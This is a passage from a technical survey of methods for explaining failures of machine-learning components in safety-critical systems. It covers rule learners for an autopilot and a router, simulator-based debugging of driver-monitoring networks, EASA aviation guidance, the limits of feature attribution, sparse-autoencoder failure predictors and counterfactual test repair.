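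Jodat and colleagues kept only rules for which every matching test in the data had failed, and removed any rule that another one already implied. They were left with 56 rules for the autopilot and seven for the router. The rules are short. Autopilot rules average three parameters and four conditions, and router rules average two parameters and three conditions. Their perfect record in the data is weaker evidence than it seems, because the surrogates supplied some of the labels and the rule learner chose its rules to fit the same tests.

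Jodat and colleagues compared the 56 rules for the autopilot with the aircraft's handbook and confirmed that 47 describe unreasonable tests. For example, the learner found a rule about a nose-down aircraft with almost no throttle, including the limits of those conditions, and the handbook explains why an aircraft cannot climb under them. The other nine rules may describe more unreasonable tests or real faults in the autopilot, and engineers cannot tell which from the rules alone.

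All 47 confirmed rules depended on the larger set of tests that the surrogates made possible. Jodat and colleagues could not have derived any of them from the first set of runs alone.

A network engineer with more than 25 years of experience reviewed the seven rules for the router and approved all of them. Six involved traffic limits close to values the engineer already knew. For example, one predicts failure when class 6 reaches 91% of its limit and class 7 reaches 87%. The engineer still found these rules useful because they replaced estimates from experience with measurements.

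The seventh rule was new to the expert:

class 5 + class 6 + class 7 > 0.75 × (the sum of their maximum bandwidths)

When this condition holds, quality becomes unacceptable across the whole network. The expert could not have predicted either the combination of classes or the limit. The rule prompted an investigation of the source code of the traffic-management algorithm, CAKE, and this confirmed that these three classes have priority over the others. Heavy traffic in them can therefore spoil the connection for everyone else.

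Here a region description led people to a mechanism, partly because CAKE is ordinary software and they could look for an explanation in its code. A neural network that steers an aircraft has no corresponding line of code that gives priority to shadows.

The other was Jodat and colleagues' decision, before the rule learner started, to let the rules refer to sums of classes as well as individual ones, because they knew that traffic adds up. Eight classes allow 247 sums of two or more. For each way of choosing tests, they trained one model on each sum and one on the individual classes, and kept the two options that exceeded 80% accuracy. Rules limited to individual classes could not have expressed the limit on the total so simply.

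The expert's approval is encouraging, but it comes from one person who saw only rules the researchers had selected. The study does not show whether the expert would have rejected a plausible but wrong rule.

*Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Jodat, 2026) extends this line of work to driving systems and checks learned conditions against documents more systematically. For each condition, a language model retrieves related sentences from the system's documentation. Human annotators then judge whether the sentences fully support the condition, partly support it, contradict it or are unrelated to it. This check requires the relevant behaviour to be documented, as it was in the aircraft handbook.

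### From real photographs to simulator settings

The rule learners in these studies need a value for every input parameter. Simulator tests come with those values, but an engineer may also have hundreds of photographs of real drivers on which a network fails, with no record of head angle or light direction. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method that finds simulated images, with known parameter values, that resemble the failing photographs.

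They tested it with IEE Sensing, which makes sensors for car interiors. The company's networks estimate which way a driver's head is turned and where the facial features are, for purposes such as detecting drowsiness. Engineers first train these networks on simulated people, then adjust and test them with real photographs. A failure in this study is any wrong output from the network, so some failures might be harmless in the full system, as with the two tracker networks.

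SEDE starts from the test-set photographs on which the network fails. It uses an earlier tool, HUDD, to group photographs that produce similar heatmaps inside the network, assuming that the failures in each group share a cause. Engineers could inspect each group by eye, but they might notice that the heads all face left and miss that the light also comes from a particular angle.

For each group, SEDE runs three evolutionary searches, in which each candidate is a list of simulator settings. The first search looks for varied images that belong to the group. To decide whether an image belongs, the software measures the distance between its heatmap and that of the group's most central photograph. It then divides this distance by the group's radius, which is the distance from the central photograph to the farthest one. With *D* for the result, the search minimises this score:

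score = similarity to the other images found, if *D* ≤ 1

score = *D*, if *D* > 1

Suppose the group's radius is 20. An image at a distance of 30 is outside the group and scores 1.5. An image at a distance of 12 is inside, so its score depends on how similar it is to the others. Similarity never exceeds 1, so any image inside the group has a lower (better) score than any image outside it. The search therefore enters the group first and then spreads out within it.

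Variety matters because a rule learner cannot separate a cause from a coincidence if the two always occur together. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a search that produces only images of blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees. A rule learned from these images might mention eye colour even if eye colour has no effect on the network.

The second search finds a failing image close to each of the varied ones. The third finds a passing image as close as possible to each failing one. Each pair has one image on either side of the safety boundary, which helps the rule learner locate the boundary precisely. The process takes a lot of computation because the software must generate an image, run the network on it and compute a heatmap for every candidate.

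A rule learner called PART then turns the settings of the passing and failing images into an ordered list. The software applies the first rule that fits and ignores the rest. Fahmy and colleagues give this example, in which *Y* is how far the head is turned to one side and *Z* is how far it is tilted, both in degrees:

1. If *Y* > 50.34, the network fails.
2. If *Y* < 13.34, it is correct.
3. If *Z* > 60 and *Y* > 30, it fails.
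4. If *Z* ≤ 60, it is correct.
5. Otherwise, it fails.

Each rule is easy to read, but its meaning depends on the rules above it. A reader who took the fourth rule alone would conclude that the network is reliable whenever the head is not strongly tilted, although the first rule predicts failure for a head turned by 55 degrees. The third rule is unnecessary, since the fifth would give the same answer in those cases. The whole list reduces to saying that the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60 degrees.

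Even this sentence describes only angles and doesn't explain the errors. Fahmy and colleagues point out that one eye is barely visible when a head is turned more than about 50 degrees, which probably explains the errors on turned heads. But the model also fails on tilted heads when that eye is visible, so visibility doesn't explain those errors.

In three case studies from IEE Sensing, the rules identified regions where the networks' accuracy dropped by up to 80%. Fahmy and colleagues then generated new images with settings inside these regions and retrained the networks on them. Accuracy improved by up to 18 percentage points. Both figures are maximums, so the change may be smaller for a typical region or network. As with the office robot, the improvement doesn't establish why the networks had failed.

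Fahmy and colleagues also intend the rules for risk assessment. ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires engineers to identify the events that trigger dangerous behaviour. An engineer who knows that a network fails when the driver's head is turned by more than a certain angle can estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far. The misread photographs alone would not be enough for this estimate, because the engineer needs a list of angles.

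The weakest step in SEDE is matching simulated images to the photographs. SEDE treats two images as similar if their heatmaps are similar, but a network may produce similar heatmaps for different reasons. The simulator must also be able to reproduce the cause of the failure. If real drivers wear glasses that reflect the light and the simulator has no setting for reflections, the search can only find the nearest images the simulator can make, and the rules will describe those. Fahmy and colleagues report that HUDD has traced some failures to limits on what a simulator can control, so this problem does occur. Engineers can guard against it by comparing the simulated images with the original photographs before they rely on a rule.

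When the failing test images come from a simulator, their settings are already known. Engineers can then group the failures and train a rule learner on them directly, as long as there are enough failures to learn from.

### What aviation guidance asks of an explanation

He and Schumann designed their analysis around guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft. The guidance, EASA's first concept paper on machine learning, was published in 2021 and covers "Level 1" systems. EASA has its own scale of levels, and when it released the paper, it defined Level 1 as assistance to a human. He and Schumann instead explain the term with the levels that car makers use for driving automation.

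The newest version of the guidance is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released in June 2026 and opened for comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | EASA's description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Human augmentation or assistance |
| 2 | Cooperation and collaboration between a human and AI |
| 3 | Advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent |

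The difference matters for the runway tracker, which He and Schumann describe as steering uncrewed aircraft by itself. That sounds closer to Level 3 than to Level 1. If so, the guidance they followed was written for systems in which a person is much better placed to notice a mistake. Issue 03 is the first version to explore Level 3.

EASA asks for different explanations for different people. *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, says that users, organisations and authorities need enough information to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the safety risk and the circumstances of use. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, which covers Levels 1 and 2, separates explanations for development and for investigation after operations from those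 given during operation.

A region description can meet part of this request. Users can learn one of the tracker's limitations from its operating hours, and developers can learn about others in more detail from the maps of brightness and dirt. The assumptions behind these descriptions are harder to see. A user who reads only the hours would not learn that the tests took place in clear weather or that success meant staying within 40 feet of the centre line. The hours also don't help anyone understand a particular output, such as a sudden turn at 11 a.m.

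EASA also wants evidence that a system works safely within its operating limits, which EASA calls the declared operational domain. SYSAI's maps can help engineers choose those limits, but the engineers would still need new runs to check them. According to He and Schumann's summary of the 2021 guidance, developers should judge whether their explanations and their evidence about training are sufficient, and add safeguards if they are not. He and Schumann present their runtime monitor as one such safeguard.

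The concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, published in September 2026, the comment period closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, so it may not apply to an aircraft that taxis with nobody on board. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

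## Feature attribution, heatmaps and internal features

Feature attribution can address questions that can't be answered from the runway tracker's operating hours, such as why the aircraft turned suddenly at 11 a.m. It scores how much each input contributed to that one output. The inputs can be test parameters or the pixels of a camera image, and a heatmap shows the scores for the pixels.

### Three ways to compute the scores

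Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a failing run, an engineer picks a baseline, such as a run that passed. The engineer then switches the parameters one at a time from the baseline's values to the failing run's values and notes how much the output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so a parameter's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. For parameter *j* in a set *N* of *n* parameters, this is

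*φ*ⱼ = Σ (over *S* ⊆ *N* without *j*) [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the output when the parameters in *S* have the failing run's values and all others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parameters in *S* come before *j*. SHAP, the best-known tool for this, averages over many baselines, usually taken from the training data.

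LIME fits a linear surrogate model around one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and finds the weighted sum of the input's features that best matches the results, with the closest copies counting most. Each feature's weight is its score. For an image, LIME usually scores patches instead of single pixels.

A gradient heatmap shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It takes very little computation, but the engineer needs access to the network's internals. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image *b*, often a black one, to the actual image *x*:

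*φ*ⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ ( *b* + *α*(*x* − *b*) ) d*α*

### Two systems with the same scores

Suppose one system fails only when two parameters are both above 0.6, and another fails when at least one is above 0.6. In the failing run both parameters are 0.9, and in the baseline both are 0.2. In the table, a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0.

| Parameters switched to 0.9 | Fails if both are high | Fails if either is high |
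|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The failure appears at the second switch in the "both" system and at the first in the "either" system. Each parameter is switched first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of one half in the two systems. Attributing the margin instead of the failure doesn't distinguish the systems. The margin is 0.6 minus the smaller parameter in the "both" system and 0.6 minus the larger one in the "either" system. It falls from 0.4 to −0.3 in each system, and each parameter gets half of this change, −0.35.

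The region descriptions of the two systems differ by one word, "and" for the "both" system and "or" for the "either" system. Lowering one parameter is enough to fix the "both" system, but the "either" system passes only if both parameters are low. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the "both" system fails in 16% of conditions and the "either" system in 64%.

Averaging over many baselines does not fully solve the problem. With all those conditions as baselines, each parameter scores 0.42 in the "both" system and 0.18 in the "either" system. But the two scores must add up to 1 minus the overall failure rate, so the difference reflects only how often the systems fail. A third system, which fails when both parameters exceed 0.2, has the same 64% failure rate as the "either" system and the same scores of 0.18. Yet lowering one parameter would prevent its failure, while the "either"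 system needs both lowered.

If LIME's altered copies stayed within 0.1 of the failing run, every copy would fail in both systems, so the linear surrogate would be flat and both scores would be zero. The gradient of the verdict is also zero there.

Adding a score for the pair distinguishes the systems. This score is the effect of switching both together minus the effects of switching each alone, which is 1 for the "both" system and −1 for the "either" system. Six parameters form only 15 pairs, but the pixels in a 10,000-pixel image form about 50 million. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead scores groups of features. It proves that group scores can represent some simple functions that single-feature scores cannot, even when the functions have only one group of correlated features.

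### Cues that nobody named

Attribution has the great advantage of working on raw images without a list of named conditions. A heatmap of one of TaxiNet's afternoon images might have highlighted the edge of the aircraft's shadow, which was not among the test parameters. Engineers can also compute heatmaps for photographs from the field without a simulator.

Two early successes made the approach popular. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed a photographer's watermark in the heatmap of a network that distinguished cars from horses, and found that it appeared in only one of the two classes. Ordinary testing can easily miss such cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same misleading correlations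 as the training data, so a network that relies on them keeps its high average accuracy.

A heatmap shows where in an image the network is responding, but an engineer still has to work out what matters there. If the heatmap highlights the pixels around a shadow, the network might be responding to the darkness, the sharp edge or a runway marking that the shadow partly covers. Each possibility would require different training images.

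### When a score is no better than a guess

A large score for time of day doesn't guarantee that changing the time will change the result, although engineers often read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this reading can fail badly for methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

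With a single parameter, completeness alone determines the score. Suppose the parameter is time of day, and an aircraft strays 12 m from the centre line in a run at 3 p.m. and 2 m on average in the baseline runs. The score for time of day must then be 10 m. Because this score compares 3 p.m. only with the baseline times, an engineer can't use it to work out whether waiting until 4 p.m. would make the deviation larger or smaller.

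The main theorem extends this to any number of features. An engineer wants to decide between two accounts of how the output behaves near the input, for example that it rises with the feature or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the engineer's decision rule gets each of the two cases right. For any rule that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Feature attribution scores can be no better than a coin flip for inferring how a model behaves near an input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by choosing any behaviour near the input and any score, then changing the model far from the input until it produces that score. A model whose output rises with a feature near the input can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls. The proof requires models flexible enough to be changed in this way, as neural networks generally are. For linear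 models, most attribution methods recover the true behaviour.

Sensitivity and specificity here refer to the worst model in each class, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores correctly indicated if raising the feature raised the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

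The image test is harsh in that it treats each pixel as a separate feature. A person reading a heatmap looks at whole patches, which could be informative even if their individual pixels are not.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To learn whether a feature matters, change it at random *n* times and see whether the output moves. If the output changes by at least *ε* somewhere within a distance *δ*, and can't change faster than a rate *L*, the chance of noticing is

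1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))^*n*

For a 1% change in the output within a 5% change in the feature, and *L* = 1, five evaluations give a 92% chance. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations. A network can process 20,000 pictures quickly, but the same number of runs of the runway tracker, at three minutes each, would take six weeks.

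### Tests with planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in images to measure how often heatmaps reveal them. The wolf and watermark stories cannot provide this rate, because nobody counts the cues that heatmaps missed. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They trained other networks on pictures with stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on a cue if adding it changed the network's answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as unaffected if it did so less than 10% of the time.

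They then scored four kinds of gradient heatmap on their similarity to an ideal one that highlights only the cue, where 1 means identical. The table shows the scores for pictures with the tag.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays: network relies on tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
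| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that it was causing errors. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the heatmaps of the network that ignored the tag were even closer to the ideal than those of the network that relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur, and heatmaps of pictures without the tag did not reliably show that a network relied on it.

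Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a heatmap. The median with a heatmap was still 3 when participants had been told which kinds of cue to look for. Only one group rejected these networks, with a median of 2. That group had been told which kinds of cue to look for and had a different tool, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names.

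Later work has added to the earlier findings without overturning them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of affected and unaffected networks, and concludes that some methods may reveal unknown cues after all. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial red patch in the training pictures, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of the misread picture can't highlight the patch, because the patch isn't there. The paper's method instead searches for the training pictures that most influenced the error, and in those the patch stood out.

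*Feature salience* (2026) questions the watermark example. It argues that heatmaps highlight features because those features are visually prominent, whether or not they help with the task. The false alarms in the tag experiment fit this explanation. If it is right, Lapuschkin and colleagues learned that the watermark mattered mainly from their separate check that it was specific to one class.

Other researchers look for patterns across a whole dataset, since a single heatmap may be unrepresentative. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their scores, and tests statistically whether the rankings of related models agree. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups heatmaps to show which parts of the image models repeatedly misuse. It starts from attributes already recorded for each image,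 so it loses part of attribution's advantage over named parameters.

### Sorting hundreds of failing images

An engineer with 500 misread images would have to study 500 heatmaps, and might still overlook what the failures have in common. HUDD, the tool that SEDE uses to group images, is meant to reduce this work. According to *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022), HUDD computes heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and passes credit for it back through the layers, from each unit to the units that fed it. This produces a heatmap for the image and one for each internal layer. HUDD measures the distance between every two failing images by comparing their heatmaps unit by unit, and merges the closest images into groups. The engineer looks at a few images from each group and decides what they share,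 such as closed eyes.

HUDD also uses the groups for retraining. It searches a new pool of unlabelled photographs for those whose heatmaps are closest to a failing group. Engineers label only these, and HUDD repeats some of them in the training data so that rare kinds of failure get enough weight.

To use HUDD, engineers must modify the network to compute relevance, which they often can't do with a network they have bought. Comparing thousands of units is also slow, and many tiny differences between irrelevant units can obscure the few differences that matter. Attaoui and colleagues therefore built SAFE, which needs no access to the internals of the network under test. It passes the failing images through a second network, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and groups the images that this second network represents similarly.

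In *SAFE*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) compare the tools on networks developed with IEE Sensing. They used images from simulators, so they could list parameter values near which errors are likely, such as a gaze angle on the border between two labels, and check how many of these values the groups covered.

| | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Risky values covered, gaze direction | 71% | 92% |
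| Risky values covered, drowsiness | 50% | 64% |
| Risky values covered, head position | 60% | 80% |
| Time to form the groups | 16–65 minutes | 2.5–3.5 minutes |
| Memory | 3,551–78,641 MB | 0.82–74.2 MB |

Across six networks, an engineer who looked at five images per SAFE group would inspect a median of about 5% of the failing images. Retraining with the selected photographs improved accuracy by up to 35% over the original networks. In one group, all the people were looking to the left, possibly with one eye hidden from the camera. Attaoui and colleagues suggest more training on such images or a second camera that keeps both eyes in view. A second camera would make sense only if the hidden eye causes the failures, and an engineer can't tell that from the group alone.

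SAFE groups images using features from an unrelated network, and it covered more of the risky values than HUDD, which groups them using heatmaps from the failing network. This counts slightly against heatmaps, which should be closer to the cause of a failure than visual resemblance, because they reflect what influenced the failing network's output. Both tools analyze only failures, so their groups can't show which conditions make failure more likely.

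### Heatmaps and feature maps for the same failures

Zohdinasab's doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (2024), reports that Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella directly compared two attribution methods, LIME and integrated gradients, with feature maps like those of DeepHyperion. These maps are a kind of region description that places each input in a grid of measured, human-named features.

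The study covered one network that reads handwritten digits and another that judges whether a film review is positive. It used 250 misclassified inputs for each network. The digits were all fives misread as other digits. Only 11 came from the standard test set, because the network was so accurate, and test generators produced the rest. The reviews were all positive ones misclassified as negative. The feature maps described digits by brightness, slant and gaps in the line, and reviews by their numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs.

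A heatmap and a grid cell are too different to compare directly, so the researchers asked whether the two methods sort the failures into the same groups. They clustered inputs with similar heatmaps and treated each filled grid cell as a group. For a group from one method, let *p*ᵢ be the share of its members that belong to group *i* of the other method. The group's impurity is

*GI* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

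Impurity is zero if the other method also groups all the members together. Similarity is 1 minus the average impurity. The researchers computed similarity in both directions and kept the higher value.

Average similarity with the feature maps was 0.65 for integrated gradients and 0.64 for LIME. Zohdinasab considers this low, since it corresponds to about 23 misplaced members in a group of 100. Individual results ranged from 0.39 to 0.94. The highest came from comparing 44 heatmap groups with five groups based on a digit's slant. It may be less impressive than it looks, because random groups would score about 0.8 if 90% of the images of the digit 5 had a similar slant.

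Software engineering researchers then judged which explanations pointed to a plausible cause. They completed 29 questionnaires about digits and 19 about reviews, each covering ten failures. For each failure, they could choose any number of the three explanations, or none. The table shows how often they chose each.

| Explanation | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated gradients | 30% | 66% |
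| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None of them | 37% | 13% |

Across both networks, participants rejected all three explanations in 28% of cases. For digits, no method was clearly the best, and preferences varied by image. In one case, 23 of the 29 participants chose integrated gradients and five chose the feature map. The heatmap highlighted the pixels that rounded off the top of a 5 and closed it into a loop, making it look like a 9. Brightness, slant and gaps could not describe this change. In another case, 12 chose the feature map and two chose integrated gradients.

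Reviews were easier, probably because a highlighted word, unlike a highlighted pixel, already means something to a reader. For one misjudged review, 14 of the 19 participants accepted a heatmap that highlighted the word "stupid", and 11 accepted the feature map's count, which showed more negative words than positive ones. The two explanations are compatible, and a developer could learn from both.

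The participants judged how plausible the explanations were, and nobody tested whether their choices were right. One could delete the word "stupid", or erase the pixels that closed the loop, and run the network again to see whether its output changed. Without this test, a high score in this study means that an explanation matched what people already believed about fives and film reviews.

### Features inside the network

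Heatmaps connect an output to the input. A newer line of work looks at what happens in between. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, but a single number usually takes part in many unrelated patterns and has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activations in terms of a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns to reconstruct the original activations *z* from these features *h*, with a penalty for using too many:

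loss = ‖reconstruction − *z*‖² + *λ* Σ |*h*ₘ|

Ideally, each feature will stand for one thing a person can recognise, such as a guitar. Nobody has to name the features beforehand, so they might, like a heatmap, reveal a cue that engineers had not thought of.

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses such features to predict the errors of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by finding the label whose text fits it best. The autoencoder has 49,152 features. For each picture, the 300 most active features go to a small network, which predicts whether CLIP's answer is correct. If the network predicts an error, it also predicts whether the picture is ordinary, corrupted (for example by blur) or manipulated by an attacker. Ma and colleagues train the autoencoder and the network separately, then together, so that the autoencoder learns features that help to predict errors.

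FailSAE is evaluated by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, where guessing would score 50%. It reached 94%, 86% and 81% on three standard image collections, compared with 92%, 81% and 78% for the best earlier method. These gains are modest, and the main attraction is that the features might explain the errors.

Ma and colleagues compared the 1,000 features most often active in correct answers with the 1,000 most often active in errors. In correct answers, 703 of the features were specific to a class of object. In errors, 586 were class-specific for ordinary pictures, 616 for corrupted ones and 627 for attacks. Vaguer features, many related to the style of the picture, replaced some of the class-specific ones. For instance, when corruption made CLIP misread a triumphal arch, a feature for the underside of such arches dropped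 out. The comparison describes the error inside the network, but an engineer can't learn from it why the feature dropped out or which real conditions would cause that.

Many features also lack a clear meaning. Ma and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of the strongest 5% of features. The pictures shared a recognisable class of object for only 627 of these 2,458 features, about a quarter.

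Their attempts to repair errors come closer to a causal test. For attacks that paste a patch onto the picture, they slid a mask across the image to find a position where the predicted risk fell sharply. Covering that area corrected 81% of such errors on the largest collection, which is good evidence that the covered area was responsible. They also switched off internal features. In one example, CLIP mistook a truck for a car, and switching off the features associated with cars changed its answer to "truck". This is weaker evidence about the cause, because removing everything that supports an answer will tend to change it, whatever produced the mistake.

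In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) apply the same idea to OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera pictures and a written instruction. They ran it 500 times in simulation on ten kitchen and household tasks, and it succeeded in just over half the runs. They then used a simple statistical model to predict each run's outcome from the average activity of 2,048 features over the last 40 steps.

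A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed run. They restored the simulator to an earlier moment, let the robot continue four times with some randomness, and looked for the moment after which almost no continuation succeeded. The table shows how well the alarms worked on runs held back for testing.

| Alarm when predicted risk exceeds | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Typical warning time |
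|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Settings that catch most failures also interrupt most successful runs, while settings that rarely interrupt the robot miss two out of three failures. A runtime monitor could still use these signals because they are available on board the robot.

To interpret individual features, Rogers and colleagues ranked the runs by how strongly each feature was active. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was strongest, 29 failed, and they came from four different tasks. In those runs, the arm had typically almost stopped moving beside the object it was meant to pick up. Rogers and colleagues then gave another model clips of the moments when a feature became active, and it generated a description, such as a gripper hovering near the handle of a coffee pot without moving it. To check the descriptions,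 they gave a separate model only the text and had it predict how active the feature would be in new clips. Its predictions scored 76% on the same scale, where 50% is guessing, compared with 58% when the descriptions were swapped between features. One description led to predictions worse than guessing, so Rogers and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis.

Some of the features may be less informative than their failure rates suggest. Three others also had 29 failures in their 30 strongest runs, but all those runs came from a single task, in which the robot had to put two coffee pots on a stove. The robot failed that task 88% of the time, so a feature that merely recognised the two pots would have had about 26 failures in 30 runs. Rogers and colleagues call the features markers of success or failure rather than causes. A feature that responds to an arm stalled beside a pot, for example,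 would be detecting a failure that has already begun.

### Attribution applied to a surrogate

Engineers can also compute attributions for an emulator of the whole system. A failing run with six parameters can be combined with a baseline in 64 ways, so SHAP with 100 baselines needs up to 6,400 results to explain one failure. Simulating them all could take 13 days at three minutes per run, but an emulator can supply them in seconds. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* recommends training an emulator, often on only a few dozen runs, and then applying SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots to it.

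A partial dependence plot shows the emulator's prediction for each value of one parameter, averaged over the others. It can distinguish the two systems that Shapley values could not. As the first parameter passes 0.6, the predicted failure rate jumps from 0 to 40% in the "both" system and from 40% to 100% in the "either" system. Keeping this parameter low would therefore prevent every failure in the "both" system but leave many in the "either" system. However, averaging can hide opposite effects. Dark cloud worsened TaxiNet's performance in the morning and improved it in the afternoon, so a plot of cloud averaged over the whole day might be nearly flat.

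All these scores explain the emulator, and they apply to the real system only as far as the emulator has learned how that system works. Palar and colleagues note that attribution methods struggle when inputs are highly correlated, as they often are in engineering. If bright scenes in the data nearly always have high contrast, an emulator can fit the runs equally well with either parameter, and the scores will be high for whichever one it uses. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* suggests comparing explanations from several emulators, and from the simulator where possible, and collecting more runs where they disagree. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because emulators trained on the same runs are missing the same information.

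*QuantiVA* avoids the problem because its proofs don't depend on the Shapley values. For the runway tracker, engineers could combine an emulator with heatmaps. The emulator takes the time of day as an input but not the camera pictures, so its attributions could link failures to the afternoon but not to the shadow. Engineers could use it to find the afternoon runs most likely to fail, then compute heatmaps for the pictures that the network received in those runs.

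## Counterfactual and causal explanations of a single failure

When TaxiNet leaves the runway at the intersection on a clear afternoon, region descriptions give an investigator two possible causes. A heatmap might highlight the shadow, the place where the markings disappear, or both. To find out which condition made this run fail, the investigator has to change one of them and rerun the test.

### Searching for a small change that makes the run pass

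Ghazal and colleagues automate this search with DeCaF, a tool for systems modelled in the design software Simulink. Their main example is an automatic gearbox whose engine must stay below 4,750 RPM. Each test lasts 50 seconds and consists of seven throttle settings (from 0 to 100) and three brake settings (from 0 to 325), each held for an equal share of the time.

To collect training data, DeCaF runs many separate searches for tests that violate the requirement and keeps the worst test from each, with its verdict. It then trains a predictor on these tests. For each failing test, it looks for nearby settings that the predictor classifies as passing, using random changes, a genetic search or the closest passing tests in the training data. Finally, it replays each candidate in the simulator to check whether the requirement holds.

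In the gearbox example, DeCaF found a passing test by changing two throttle settings and one brake setting. It generalised the change into a rule with three conditions:

- throttle at most 54.5 for the first 7 seconds
- throttle at most 59.3 for about 7 seconds, starting at second 36
- brake at least 212.3 from second 17 to second 33

Ghazal and colleagues describe the failure as the engine exceeding 4,750 RPM within ten seconds. If the requirement covers only those ten seconds, the second and third conditions come too late to affect the result, and only easing off the throttle at the start prevented the failure. The rule accurately describes the passing test, but an engineer who read all three conditions as causes would be wrong about the last two.

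The replay, rather than the predictor, provides the causal evidence because it runs the same system on the same test with only the chosen settings changed. It also exposes the predictor's mistakes, which are common among the candidate changes. A random forest classified 92% of tests correctly on average, but 30% of the changes that the genetic search found with it failed on replay. A search for the smallest change ends close to the predicted safety boundary, where a predictor makes most of its mistakes.

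Ghazal and colleagues tried DeCaF on the gearbox, an adaptive cruise control and a line of five cars. They describe no learned component in any of these systems. The table shows averages for six combinations of search method and predictor. "Changes needed" is the share of successful repairs in which undoing part of the change brought the failure back. "Precision of the rule" is the share of tests that passed among new tests satisfying the rule.

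| Search method and predictor | Failures repaired | Changes needed | Precision of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest passing tests, model tree | 82% | 55% | 71% |
| Genetic search, random forest | 70% | 72% | 69% |
| Closest passing tests, random forest | 61% | 62% | 72% |
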